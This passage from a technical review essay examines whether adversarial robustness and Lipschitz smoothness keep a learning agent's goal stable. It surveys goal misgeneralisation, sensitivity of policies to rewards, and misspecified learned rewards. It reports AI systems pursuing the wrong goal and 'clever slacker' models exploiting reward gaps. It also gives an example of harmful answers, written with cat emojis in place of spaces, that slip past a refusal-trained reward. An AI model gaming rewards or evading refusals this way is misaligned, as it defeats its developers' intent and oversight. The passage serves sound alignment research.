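They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes red and most in the other five green, raising one colour channel by 0.25, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures, plausibly because an attacker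 limited to small changes cannot remove such a strong tint. A network can therefore score high on adversarial robustness while relying heavily on a feature that its designers would want it to ignore.

More recent work on ordinary networks shows that a test can easily miss such reliance. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of spatial frequencies, about 5% of those in an ImageNet picture, that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures. They can improve performance on unfamiliar pictures that keep the original textures, but they reduce it on cartoons and sketches.

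No newer study seems to have repeated the full twenty-network comparison on current models. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) looked more broadly at whether properties such as a preference for shape over texture explain how well networks generalise. Adversarially trained networks often followed trends unrelated to those of other networks, so results for one group may not carry over to the other.

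### When ℓ∞ training helps

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations make a classifier rely *less* on a spurious feature. In its model, the core feature always matches the label, and the spurious feature matches it with probability ζ. Each feature's values form two clusters, and the feature's separability is the distance between the clusters relative to their spread.

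Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the network and the perturbations change together. The researchers therefore train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They compare the two on test data in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

When ζ is moderate, training against ℓ∞ perturbations improves accuracy on this test across a wide range of separabilities. When the spurious feature nearly always agrees with the label, this training improves accuracy if the core feature is the more separable one and can reduce it otherwise. Training against ℓ2 perturbations does not consistently improve accuracy.

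As a rough illustration, suppose the core and spurious features both take values near 1 and −1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 70% of the time. Measured towards the correct label, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 reduces both averages by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.3. The core feature loses a tenth of its signal and the spurious feature loses a quarter, so training against this attack favours relying less on the spurious feature. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights are roughly proportional to the signals, both features lose about the same fraction, and their relative value barely changes.

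This result fits the one from Lunk and colleagues. If ℓ∞ training favours few inputs, it should tend to keep the clearest signal and drop weaker ones, which helps when the core feature gives the clearest signal. But in CoinRun's training levels, ζ was effectively 1 for the cue "right". On this analysis, ℓ∞ training would favour the coin only if the coin were the easier feature to learn from, and the agents learned the wrong goal because something else was easier.

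Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. They point out that separability is hard to measure in real data. A designer therefore can't yet use the result to predict whether ℓ∞ training will help on a particular task.

### Robust features on new tasks

Features from robust networks can transfer better to new tasks, which seems to conflict with the results on backgrounds. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reused features from networks trained on ImageNet for twelve other classification tasks, training only a new final layer for each. The best robust network had a higher average accuracy than the best ordinary one on each of the twelve tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. On CIFAR-10, the robust features reached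 95.5% and the ordinary ones 81.3%, while on a collection of textures they reached 70.4% and 70.3%.

Retraining the whole network on each new task shrank the robust networks' advantage. On CIFAR-10, the robust network scored 98.7% and the ordinary one 97.7%, and on two tasks the ordinary network was slightly ahead. Robust networks were also better starting points for learning to locate and outline objects in images.

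The best training radius was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and about a tenth of that for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the right radius depends on how fine the relevant details are, because a network trained to ignore larger changes will miss finer details. When they reduced all the images to the same low resolution, the accuracy curves for the different tasks became much more alike, which supports this idea. They left open why robust networks transfer so well.

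Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues released. Networks from this collection therefore provide better features for new tasks, but also depend more on backgrounds when they aren't retrained. These findings are compatible because transfer comes with new labels, from which the new final layer can learn which of the available features matter. An agent that meets a moved coin after training gets no such correction. Better features would make the intended goal easier to learn from new examples, but the agent would still need those examples.

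Other studies examine whether robustness itself transfers to new settings. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Both resistance to attacks and certified robustness carried over, and visual similarity between the old and new images was a poor predictor of how much. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives theoretical support for such transfer in a simplified kind of transformer. After adversarial training on a family of classification tasks, the model can learn a new task from clean examples in its input and still resist attacks. Ordinary pretraining cannot reach the same robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples. These results are reasonable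 evidence that robustness need not disappear as soon as the setting changes, but they don't settle which features a network has learned, because it can resist small disturbances in a new setting while relying on either kind of feature.

### Atari agents under changed brightness

The evidence on agents is thinner. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each available action and taking the best one. Some had ordinary training. Others used one of two methods for resisting small changes to the screen:

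- SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training if some change within the allowed radius could make another action overtake the chosen one.
- RADIAL, the method that Oikarinen and colleagues applied to CoinRun, calculates the range that each action's value can take under such changes and penalises overlaps that could lead to a worse choice.

Korkmaz changed the brightness, contrast, sharpness and position of the screen image and measured the impact on the score:

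impact = (normal score − score after the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score).

An impact of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the agent gets the minimum score. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel brought the impact close to 1 for an adversarially trained agent but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent, which had no certificate. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, even the smallest of these shifts is about three times the radius of 1/255 used to train SA-DDQN agents, so a certificate at that radius doesn't cover it.

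The comparison is less one-sided for the other changes that Korkmaz reports:

| Game and change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| BankHeist, rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Pong, blur | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |

Most of these changes ruined every agent's performance, so they are little help in judging which training is better. Korkmaz had already used the same settings to show how easily ordinary agents fail. The clear exception favours robust training, since blurring the screen in BankHeist hardly affected the SA-DDQN agent but ruined the performance of the other two. The evidence therefore doesn't support the general claim that adversarially trained agents are more fragile. They are fragile in different ways from ordinary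 agents, and they cope badly with changes in brightness.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) suggests why. The study looked for the smallest changes that would alter an agent's action. These changes contained more fine detail for ordinary agents, but for SA-DDQN agents they lay more in the low frequencies, meaning patterns that vary slowly across the screen. A uniform change in brightness is the extreme case of such a pattern, while blur mainly removes fine detail. This would fit SA-DDQN's result on blur in BankHeist, though not RADIAL's. The study also found that robust training removed some sensitivities and created others, and that in some states, changes smaller than the training radius of 1/255 could still alter the actions of SA-DDQN agents.

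Korkmaz's later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeats the conclusion that certified adversarial training leaves agents more vulnerable to natural changes. It has the same author, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Rearranged kitchens

A newer test from another group comes closer to a change of circumstances. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and deliver onion soup. The agents trained in kitchens with empty counters. Wang and Liu then made up to three changes before the start, such as leaving an onion or a dish on a counter. A person would hardly notice the difference. They chose the changes either at random or with an attack that looked for the most disruptive ones.

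The researchers compared RADIAL, with a radius that grew to 1/255 during training, with ordinary agents that had extra training time. They also trained agents from varied starting kitchens, including random and attacked ones. Averaged over the six kitchen layouts, the scores were:

| Training | Unchanged kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
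| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |

RADIAL helped a little on average when the kitchen changed, which goes against a simple reading of Korkmaz's results. But its agents scored about a third less in the unchanged kitchen, and they still lost most of their score when something was out of place. Training in varied kitchens worked much better, though those agents had already seen changes of the same kind. Wang and Liu's method first teaches the agent to act sensibly in changed kitchens, then continues with reinforcement learning. It did better still, averaging 249 under random changes and 164 under attack.

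### What a lost score says about a goal

The image studies measured accuracy and sensitivity to parts of a picture, and the agent studies measured scores, so none of these experiments measured a goal. When a change in brightness drives an Atari agent's score to the minimum, the agent probably can no longer play, but the CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues studied kept their skill. A low score doesn't distinguish these cases, because an agent that pursues the wrong thing well and one that stands still may score the same. Wang and Liu considered this question directly and observed that changes to their kitchens caused failures of capability more than goal misgeneralisation.

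The image results come closer to the third premise, because they concern which of two features a network learns to use when both predict the answer. Similarly, an agent may learn any of several goals that fit its training data. If ℓ2 training shifts a classifier from relying on birds to relying on lakes, it could plausibly shift an agent from pursuing an intended target to pursuing a larger object that always accompanies it. This is an inference from classifiers to agents, whose goals also depend on rewards, exploration and the order of training, none of which these classifiers share.

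*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured what its agents pursued, but its adversary chose whole environments rather than small changes to an observation. The paper also shows that an adversary that minimises expected reward, rather than maximising regret, can leave the wrong goal in place if some environments offer little reward to any agent. Suppose the best possible reward is 0.1 in one maze and 1 in another. An agent with the wrong goal earns 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. An adversary that minimises reward picks the first maze, where the agent already earns the maximum and has nothing left to learn. One that maximises regret picks the second, where the agent loses 0.8 by pursuing the wrong goal.

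## Why steady actions and steady goals come apart

The argument's fourth premise is that if an agent's outputs change little, its goal has not changed. This is appealing because, under the behavioural definition of a goal, two agents have the same goal if they act alike. But that definition compares two policies in the same situations, while a Lipschitz bound limits how much one policy's outputs can differ between two situations. An agent with a constant goal may have to do opposite things in two nearly identical situations, and a tiny change in what an agent values can reverse what it does.

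### A constant goal can require a sudden reversal

Suppose an agent that wants the coin stands at position 5 in the corridor from 0 to 10. It should move right if the coin is at 5.1 and left if the coin is at 4.9, although its goal is the same in both cases. If an agent keeps moving right as the coin passes from its right to its left, its outputs are steady, which is evidence that it is pursuing something other than the coin.

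Now suppose the network outputs a velocity from −1 (full speed left) to 1 (full speed right). For the agent to head for the coin at full speed in both cases, the output must change by 2 when the input changes by 0.2, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. With a constant of 1, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.2, so an agent that moves toward the coin equally fast in both cases can reach at most a tenth of full speed.

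Limiting how sharply the output can change does little harm when it only slows the agent near a coin, but it also affects choices between distant targets. Suppose there are coins at 0 and 10, and the agent's goal is to reach the nearer one. A continuous output must pass through zero as it changes from full speed left to full speed right, so the agent stands still at some position between the coins. Suppose that position is the midpoint and the Lipschitz constant is 1. An agent that starts 0.01 to the right of it needs at least 8.6 units of time to reach the coin at 10, compared with about 5 at full speed. With a constant of 0.1, it needs at least 62.

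An agent that scores a few actions and takes the highest-scoring one can reverse suddenly even if its scores are smooth. Certificates can't cover such reversals. With the coin score c − a, the certified radius is only about 0.07 when the coin is 0.1 away, and it shrinks to zero as the coin gets closer. No training method can avoid this. If every possible input had a certificate of at least some fixed radius, we could go from any input to any other in steps shorter than that radius without the action ever changing, so the agent would do the same thing everywhere.

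### Smooth robots

Robotics provides the best case for limiting sensitivity. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a 100-kilogram humanoid robot to walk. Policies trained in simulation often rely on rapid changes in torque that real motors can't produce, which makes the robot vibrate. Spectral normalisation steadied the robot about as well as an older method that penalises large gradients, and it used less memory. The task was to walk at a commanded speed while imitating recorded motion, whether or not the policy vibrated, so vibration doesn't indicate that the robot's goal has changed.

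The network's 49 inputs include noisy joint positions and velocities, as well as the commanded walking speed and turn. The bound applies equally to changes in any of them, so it caps the response to a new command as well as to noise. Shin and colleagues add a coefficient that scales the whole bound, so halving the coefficient halves the permitted response to both.

In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) penalise differences in behaviour only between states within about one time step of each other, because a single smoothness limit for all states can rule out the best policy. Their method made control smoother on three benchmark tasks without sacrificing performance, and it helped a four-legged robot cope with sudden changes in the commanded speed. Smoothing therefore doesn't always make an agent worse at responding to new instructions.

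A local limit works well when the agent rarely needs to reverse within one time step. But if a coin rolls past the agent in a single step, the penalty discourages the reversal that the goal requires. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also put extra weight on the places where the policy changes most sharply, because an average penalty kept smoothing places that were already smooth. These sharp changes may be jitter, or they may be changes the agent needs. Since this is a penalty and not a hard limit, training can still keep a sharp change that earns enough reward.

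### A small change in values can reverse a choice

The premise also fails in the other direction, because a slight change in an objective can change behaviour abruptly. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses how the best policy depends on the reward function.

The analysis uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The optimal value of an action, written Q\*, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

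Suppose someone changes the reward function from R₁ to R₂. Then

max |Q₁\* − Q₂\*| ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · max |R₁ − R₂|,

where each maximum runs over all states and actions. To see why, let r be the largest change in reward and D the largest change in value. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best next action. The first part changes by at most r and the second by at most γD, so D ≤ r + γD, which gives D ≤ r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, changing rewards by at most 0.001 changes values by at most 0.1.

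Values are therefore Lipschitz in the reward. Xu then uses Berge's theorem to analyze the actions. Under this theorem, if payoffs change gradually, the best achievable payoff does too. An option that was clearly worse can't suddenly join the set of best options, but one that was in the set can suddenly drop out.

When one action is clearly best, a small change in the reward does not change the choice. Each action's value changes by at most r / (1 − γ), so the gap between two actions' values shrinks by at most twice that. In the example above, an action that leads by more than 0.2 remains the best. This works like a certificate, except that the distance is between reward functions instead of inputs. For actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, Xu proves that the best action changes gradually as long as it stays unique for every nearby reward function.

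When two actions tie, the choice can jump. Xu's proof works backwards from the values:

1. Start with a reward function for which two actions tie, and suppose the agent picks the first.
2. Add a small amount ε to the optimal value of the second action, tapering off so that the other tied actions gain nothing.
3. Calculate the reward function that would produce these new values, by subtracting γ times the expected best next value from each one.

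The new reward function differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, the second action is now the only best one, so the agent switches to it. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't solve the problem, because with ten tied actions the favoured action's probability still rises from 10% to 100%.

Suppose an agent has two actions available and always chooses the one with the higher value. If the first action's value minus the second's changes from −0.01 to 0.01, the agent goes from never choosing the first action to always choosing it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from this choice alone would think the goal had reversed, even though the values had barely changed.

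The switch loses almost no reward, since the two actions are worth nearly the same. This is also why some distances between reward functions can limit regret. But a training reward often leaves out things that designers care about. If the reward depends only on whether a language model's answer is correct, an answer that follows the user's formatting instructions earns the same reward as one that ignores them. Xu calls a model that exploits such gaps a "clever slacker". A tiny change in the reward can determine whether such a model follows instructions.

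Ties of this kind should be common in language models, because many phrasings and lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Designers can also use these ties to shape a model's behavior. Xu discusses work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a model to keep its reasoning near a requested length by subtracting 0.0003 points for each token it was off. Xu presents this as breaking a tie, but a model that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points when a correct answer earns 1, so the change to the reward wasn't tiny.

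Xu also tested a large model that reads text and images, training it with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large shifts on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. This fits the theory but doesn't show that ties were the cause. Xu acknowledges that the theory, which concerns exactly optimal policies, leaves out the noise in practical training. Comparing one trained model with another can't separate the effect of the new reward from that noise.

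### The price of a gradual choice

Entropy regularisation makes the choice gradual. It adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for an even choice between two actions. The best policy under the combined objective is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q / α), where Q now includes future entropy bonuses. The number α is called the temperature. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is

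1 / (1 + exp(−lead / α)).

| Temperature | Lead of −0.01 | Lead of 0.01 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximiser) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.525 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the jump from 0 to 1 becomes a step from about 0.475 to 0.525. However, in the last column, where the first action is better by 0.1, the agent picks it only 73% of the time. An agent that faced ten such choices in a row would get all of them right about 4% of the time. The leads are the same in every row, so the behaviour lower in the table is steadier because of how the agent turns values into actions, not because its values are more stable.

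Xu proves that entropy regularisation makes the policy Lipschitz in the reward. If no reward changes by more than r, no action's probability changes by more than r / (2α(1 − γ)), where α is the temperature and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a reward change of 0.001 to move a probability by 0.5. At a change of 0.002 the bound reaches 1 and is useless, since no probability can change by more than that. Raising the temperature tightens the bound but makes the choices more random.

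In a single decision, a softmax at least gives the better action a higher probability. Over several steps, the entropy bonus can make the worse action more likely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small example. An agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a state where a second number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 point and any other loses 20. A positive number leads to a state where every choice loses 1 point. The agent should pick a negative number first, then one within 0.1 of zero.

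With α = 1, however, the bonus favours the second state because the agent can act at random there. Ignoring the discount, the state that requires precision has a value of log(0.2) + 1, or about −0.6, where 0.2 is the width of the range of good choices. The state where every choice loses a point has a value of log(2) − 1, or about −0.3. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC, a standard entropy-regularised method, and it settled in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, which they used for comparison and which lacks this objective, learned to choose the correct half.

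They also prove that one can add states to any task with continuous actions so that the entropy-regularised optimum does as badly as the worst policy in the original task, while the true optimum is unaffected. The proof doesn't show that such failures are typical. In simulation, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot, which sometimes require precise actions. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get around a wall, because the added randomness helped it explore.

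### A nearly correct reward can produce bad behaviour

The reward function used in training is often a learned estimate of what people want, so small errors are likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a slight error turns the best policy into the worst.

The task has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone that loses the agent 1 point per step, and a prize worth a large amount. The agent can reach the prize only through the stepping stone, and after the prize it returns to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave. If the prize is worth 100 points and the agent waits 98 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step.

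Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone some credit for leading to the prize. If that credit raises the stepping stone's reward from −1 to more than about 1.01, staying there forever scores better than completing the cycle. The error is about 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100, but an agent that maximises the learned reward now gets −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

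This mistake could arise naturally, because people often choose things as a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can treat such means as ends. Their theorems about severe misalignment cover only this example, though the researchers expect similar problems wherever large rewards are hard to revisit and a means to them is easy to hold on to.

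In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when a learned reward function with low error on its training data guarantees a good policy. Let R be the true reward function and D the distribution of states and actions used to train the learned one. The error is the average difference between the two rewards under D, divided by the range of R. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The researchers call D safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if *every* reward function with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

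Their first result is encouraging. If D gives every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. It is sufficient that

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest probability in D) · L,

where J is the total discounted reward a policy can earn. But the smallest probability makes this demanding. With a million combinations, it is at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.00000007. The researchers show that no guarantee of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2.

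For a fixed ε, a data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the states and actions it uses have a total probability below ε in D. A learned reward can greatly overrate that policy and still have a small average error, because it can be right everywhere else. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space will rarely appear in the training data. Suppose they make up one example in 10,000 and the learned reward scores them slightly above the best answers. The average error is then only about 0.0001, but a chatbot that maximises this reward gives harmful answers in that style.

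Collecting different data may not help if there are many bad policies that share no states or actions. With 100 such policies, at least one must account for 1% of the data or less, and Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is then safe for ε = 0.01.

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the language model before this stage of training. This regularisation provides a limited guarantee. The trained policy will have lower regret than the reference if D covers everything, the error is small enough and the reference isn't already optimal under the true reward with the penalty included. But D can still be unsafe if it gives too little probability to what the worst policy does. A stronger penalty reduces the probability needed but doesn't remove the problem.

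The common penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, shows why. The penalty for favouring an answer grows only with the logarithm of that answer's rarity. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If the learned reward scores that answer 2.84 instead of 0, the penalised policy gives it at least 99% of the time, even though the average error over the reference model's answers is less than 0.000003. Fluri and colleagues prove a corresponding result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, provided that every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

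All of these are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward function can fit the data, but not that training will find it, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. They also explain why Xu's bound on values is less reassuring than it might seem. The bound depends on the *largest* error in the reward anywhere, whereas training keeps the *average* error on its data low.

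### Changing the reward and changing the input

In all these results, the reward changes or goes wrong before a policy is optimised for it, and training on the altered reward produces a network with new weights. The smoothness argument concerns a finished network that receives a new input. Xu suggests that the theory also explains why language models can react abruptly to small changes in a prompt, but the proofs vary the reward, not the prompt. An ordinary policy network no longer uses the reward after training, so a proof about changed rewards doesn't apply directly to a changed input.

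A planning agent's actions can change abruptly while its reward model stays the same. An agent like PlaNet uses its prediction and reward models to rank candidate plans again after each observation, so it solves a slightly different optimisation problem each time it acts. If the difference between two plans' scores moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the agent switches plans and may end up in a very different place.

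Such an agent's plans can be unsteady even if each of its parts is smooth. Suppose the prediction model has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 per step and the reward model has a constant of 1. A small change in the observation can grow by a factor of 1.5 with each predicted step. If the agent adds up the rewards over ten steps, a plan's score can change by up to 170 times the change in the observation. Even with a much smaller factor, the agent's choice between two closely matched plans could flip.

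This link requires an agent that computes values from its current input and then picks the action with the highest value. A network that maps observations directly to actions may do neither.

A language-model agent's goal can depend more directly on its input, because the input may contain the goal itself. When Menon and colleagues edited the prompt, the GPT and Gemini models that immediately switched goals responded correctly. A limit on input sensitivity tight enough to prevent the switch would have kept them pursuing the old goal.

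## Measuring the distance between two goals

To say that a system's goal has moved a little, we need a distance between goals. Arike and colleagues write that an agent's goals can shift gradually and change its behaviour only subtly, but their drift score measures how an agent spends its budget, not how far its goal has moved. If we represent goals as reward functions, the obvious distance, which is the length of the difference between them, fails even in a very small environment.

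### Why subtracting rewards fails

For example, an agent might be in a corridor with only two places, left and right. At each step, it either stays or moves to the other place. It starts in either place with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. The reward function R gives 1 for every step that ends on the right.

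Doubling R does not change the goal. Every policy's total doubles, so the policies keep the same ranking from best to worst.

Potential shaping changes the numbers more thoroughly. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path, these terms cancel, because each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, when discounting has shrunk the subtraction by the same factor γ. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and it doesn't depend on the policy. Potential shaping therefore changes every policy's total discounted reward by the same amount.

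The table shows what happens if the left has a potential of 0 and the right has a potential of 10.

| Step | R | 2R | R with potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Move from right to left | 0 | 0 | −10 |

An agent that moves from left to right and stays there earns the same return under the shaped reward as under R, even though the shaped reward subtracts 4 points for every step it stays on the right and so looks like the opposite goal. The agent receives 6 for the move, and the later penalties total 4 after discounting, which leaves a return of 2.

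Measured by subtraction, 2R is 1.4 away from R and the shaped reward is 12.2 away, although all three rank policies identically. The rewards 0.01 · R and −0.01 · R are only 0.028 apart, but an agent maximising the first goes right and one maximising the second goes left. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under subtraction, reward functions with the same ranking can be arbitrarily far apart and reward functions with opposite rankings can be arbitrarily close.

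### A distance that follows the ranking of policies

We can also raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing the ranking of policies, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can change freely. Skalse and colleagues call these changes S′-redistribution. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

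STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that ignore these changes and nothing else. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put each reward function in a standard form that is the same for all versions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each standard form by its length, which removes differences in scale. (If the standard form is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.)
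3. Take the distance between the two results.

There are several ways to do the first step. A convenient one starts from any fixed policy. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward from following that policy from state s. The standard form gives action a in state s the value

the average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ].

In the corridor, let the fixed policy be "always stay". In the standard form, staying is then worth 0 in both places, and moving is worth what the agent gains over always staying by moving once and then staying. Under R, V is 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Moving from the left is worth 1 + 0.5 · 2 − 0 = 2, and moving from the right is worth 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so we can write the standard form of R as (2, −2).

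For the shaped reward, V is 0 on the left and −8 on the right. Moving from the left is worth 6 − 4 − 0 = 2, and moving from the right is worth −10 + 0 + 8 = −2. The standard form is again (2, −2), so standardizing has removed the shaping. Doubling R gives (4, −4), and dividing each vector by its length turns both (2, −2) and (4, −4) into (0.71, −0.71).

Each reward function is now an arrow in a plane, and only the arrow's direction matters. Larger environments need more dimensions, but Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance still behaves like an angle between two reward functions once the irrelevant differences are removed.

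The next table compares R with five other reward functions. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the normalised arrows, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward function compared with R | Distance by subtraction | Standard form | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2R | 1.4 | (4, −4) | 0 | 0 |
| R with potential shaping | 12.2 | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| R plus 0.5 for every move | 0.7 | (2.5, −1.5) | 0.12 | 0.40 |
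| 1 for every move, nothing else | 1.4 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| −R | 2.8 | (−2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

A different fixed policy in the first step could change the distances that fall between 0 and 1, but the first two rows would still be 0. Subtraction gives the shaped reward the largest distance of the five, and it gives 2R the same distance as a reward for pacing back and forth.

### How the distance limits regret

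So far, regret has meant the reward lost by not following the best policy, but Skalse and colleagues use a broader definition. Suppose R₁ is the true reward function, and someone switches from one policy to another because the new policy's total reward under a second function, R₂, is at least as high. Worst-case regret is the largest drop in total reward under R₁ that such a switch can cause, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals under R₁.

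The third row of the table shows why the broader version matters. An agent that earns an extra 0.5 for every move still does best by going right and staying there, so a perfect maximiser of this reward would behave the same as a perfect maximiser of R. But the two rewards can score imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy moves only two-thirds of the time on the left and stays once it reaches the right, while another moves at every step. Both total 2 under the reward with the bonus, but under R the first totals 1.8 and the second 1. Totals under R range from 0 to 2, so switching from the first policy to the second loses 0.8, or 40% of the range.

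Write J₁(π) for the total discounted reward of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A small sound distance therefore guarantees low regret. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

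J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If a complete distance is large, some switch would cause a large loss. The full definition also requires the distance to be 0 when each reward function ranks all policies equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions.

They also prove that any two distances with both properties, including STARC, agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, and a guarantee with a large U may have little practical use. In the corridor, with R as the true reward, worst-case regret is at most 4 times the distance in the table, so a distance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 4% of the range.

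A defender of the smoothness argument would want a bound of this form, since it limits how much can go wrong per unit of change in the goal. But a network's Lipschitz bound limits how much its outputs can change when its inputs change, and doesn't apply to the distance between two goals.

### EPIC, an earlier distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020. It first removes potential shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn from a distribution the user chooses. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards across transitions drawn from the same distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

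EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment responds to actions, which is convenient but lets transitions that never occur affect the result. Suppose two reward functions for the corridor both give a reward of 1,000 for the impossible transition of choosing to stay on the left and ending up on the right. Otherwise, one is R and the other is −R. The shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between them is close to 0, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

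Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret, but only relative to the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same reward, so EPIC isn't sound in their sense. It isn't complete either, because some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment.

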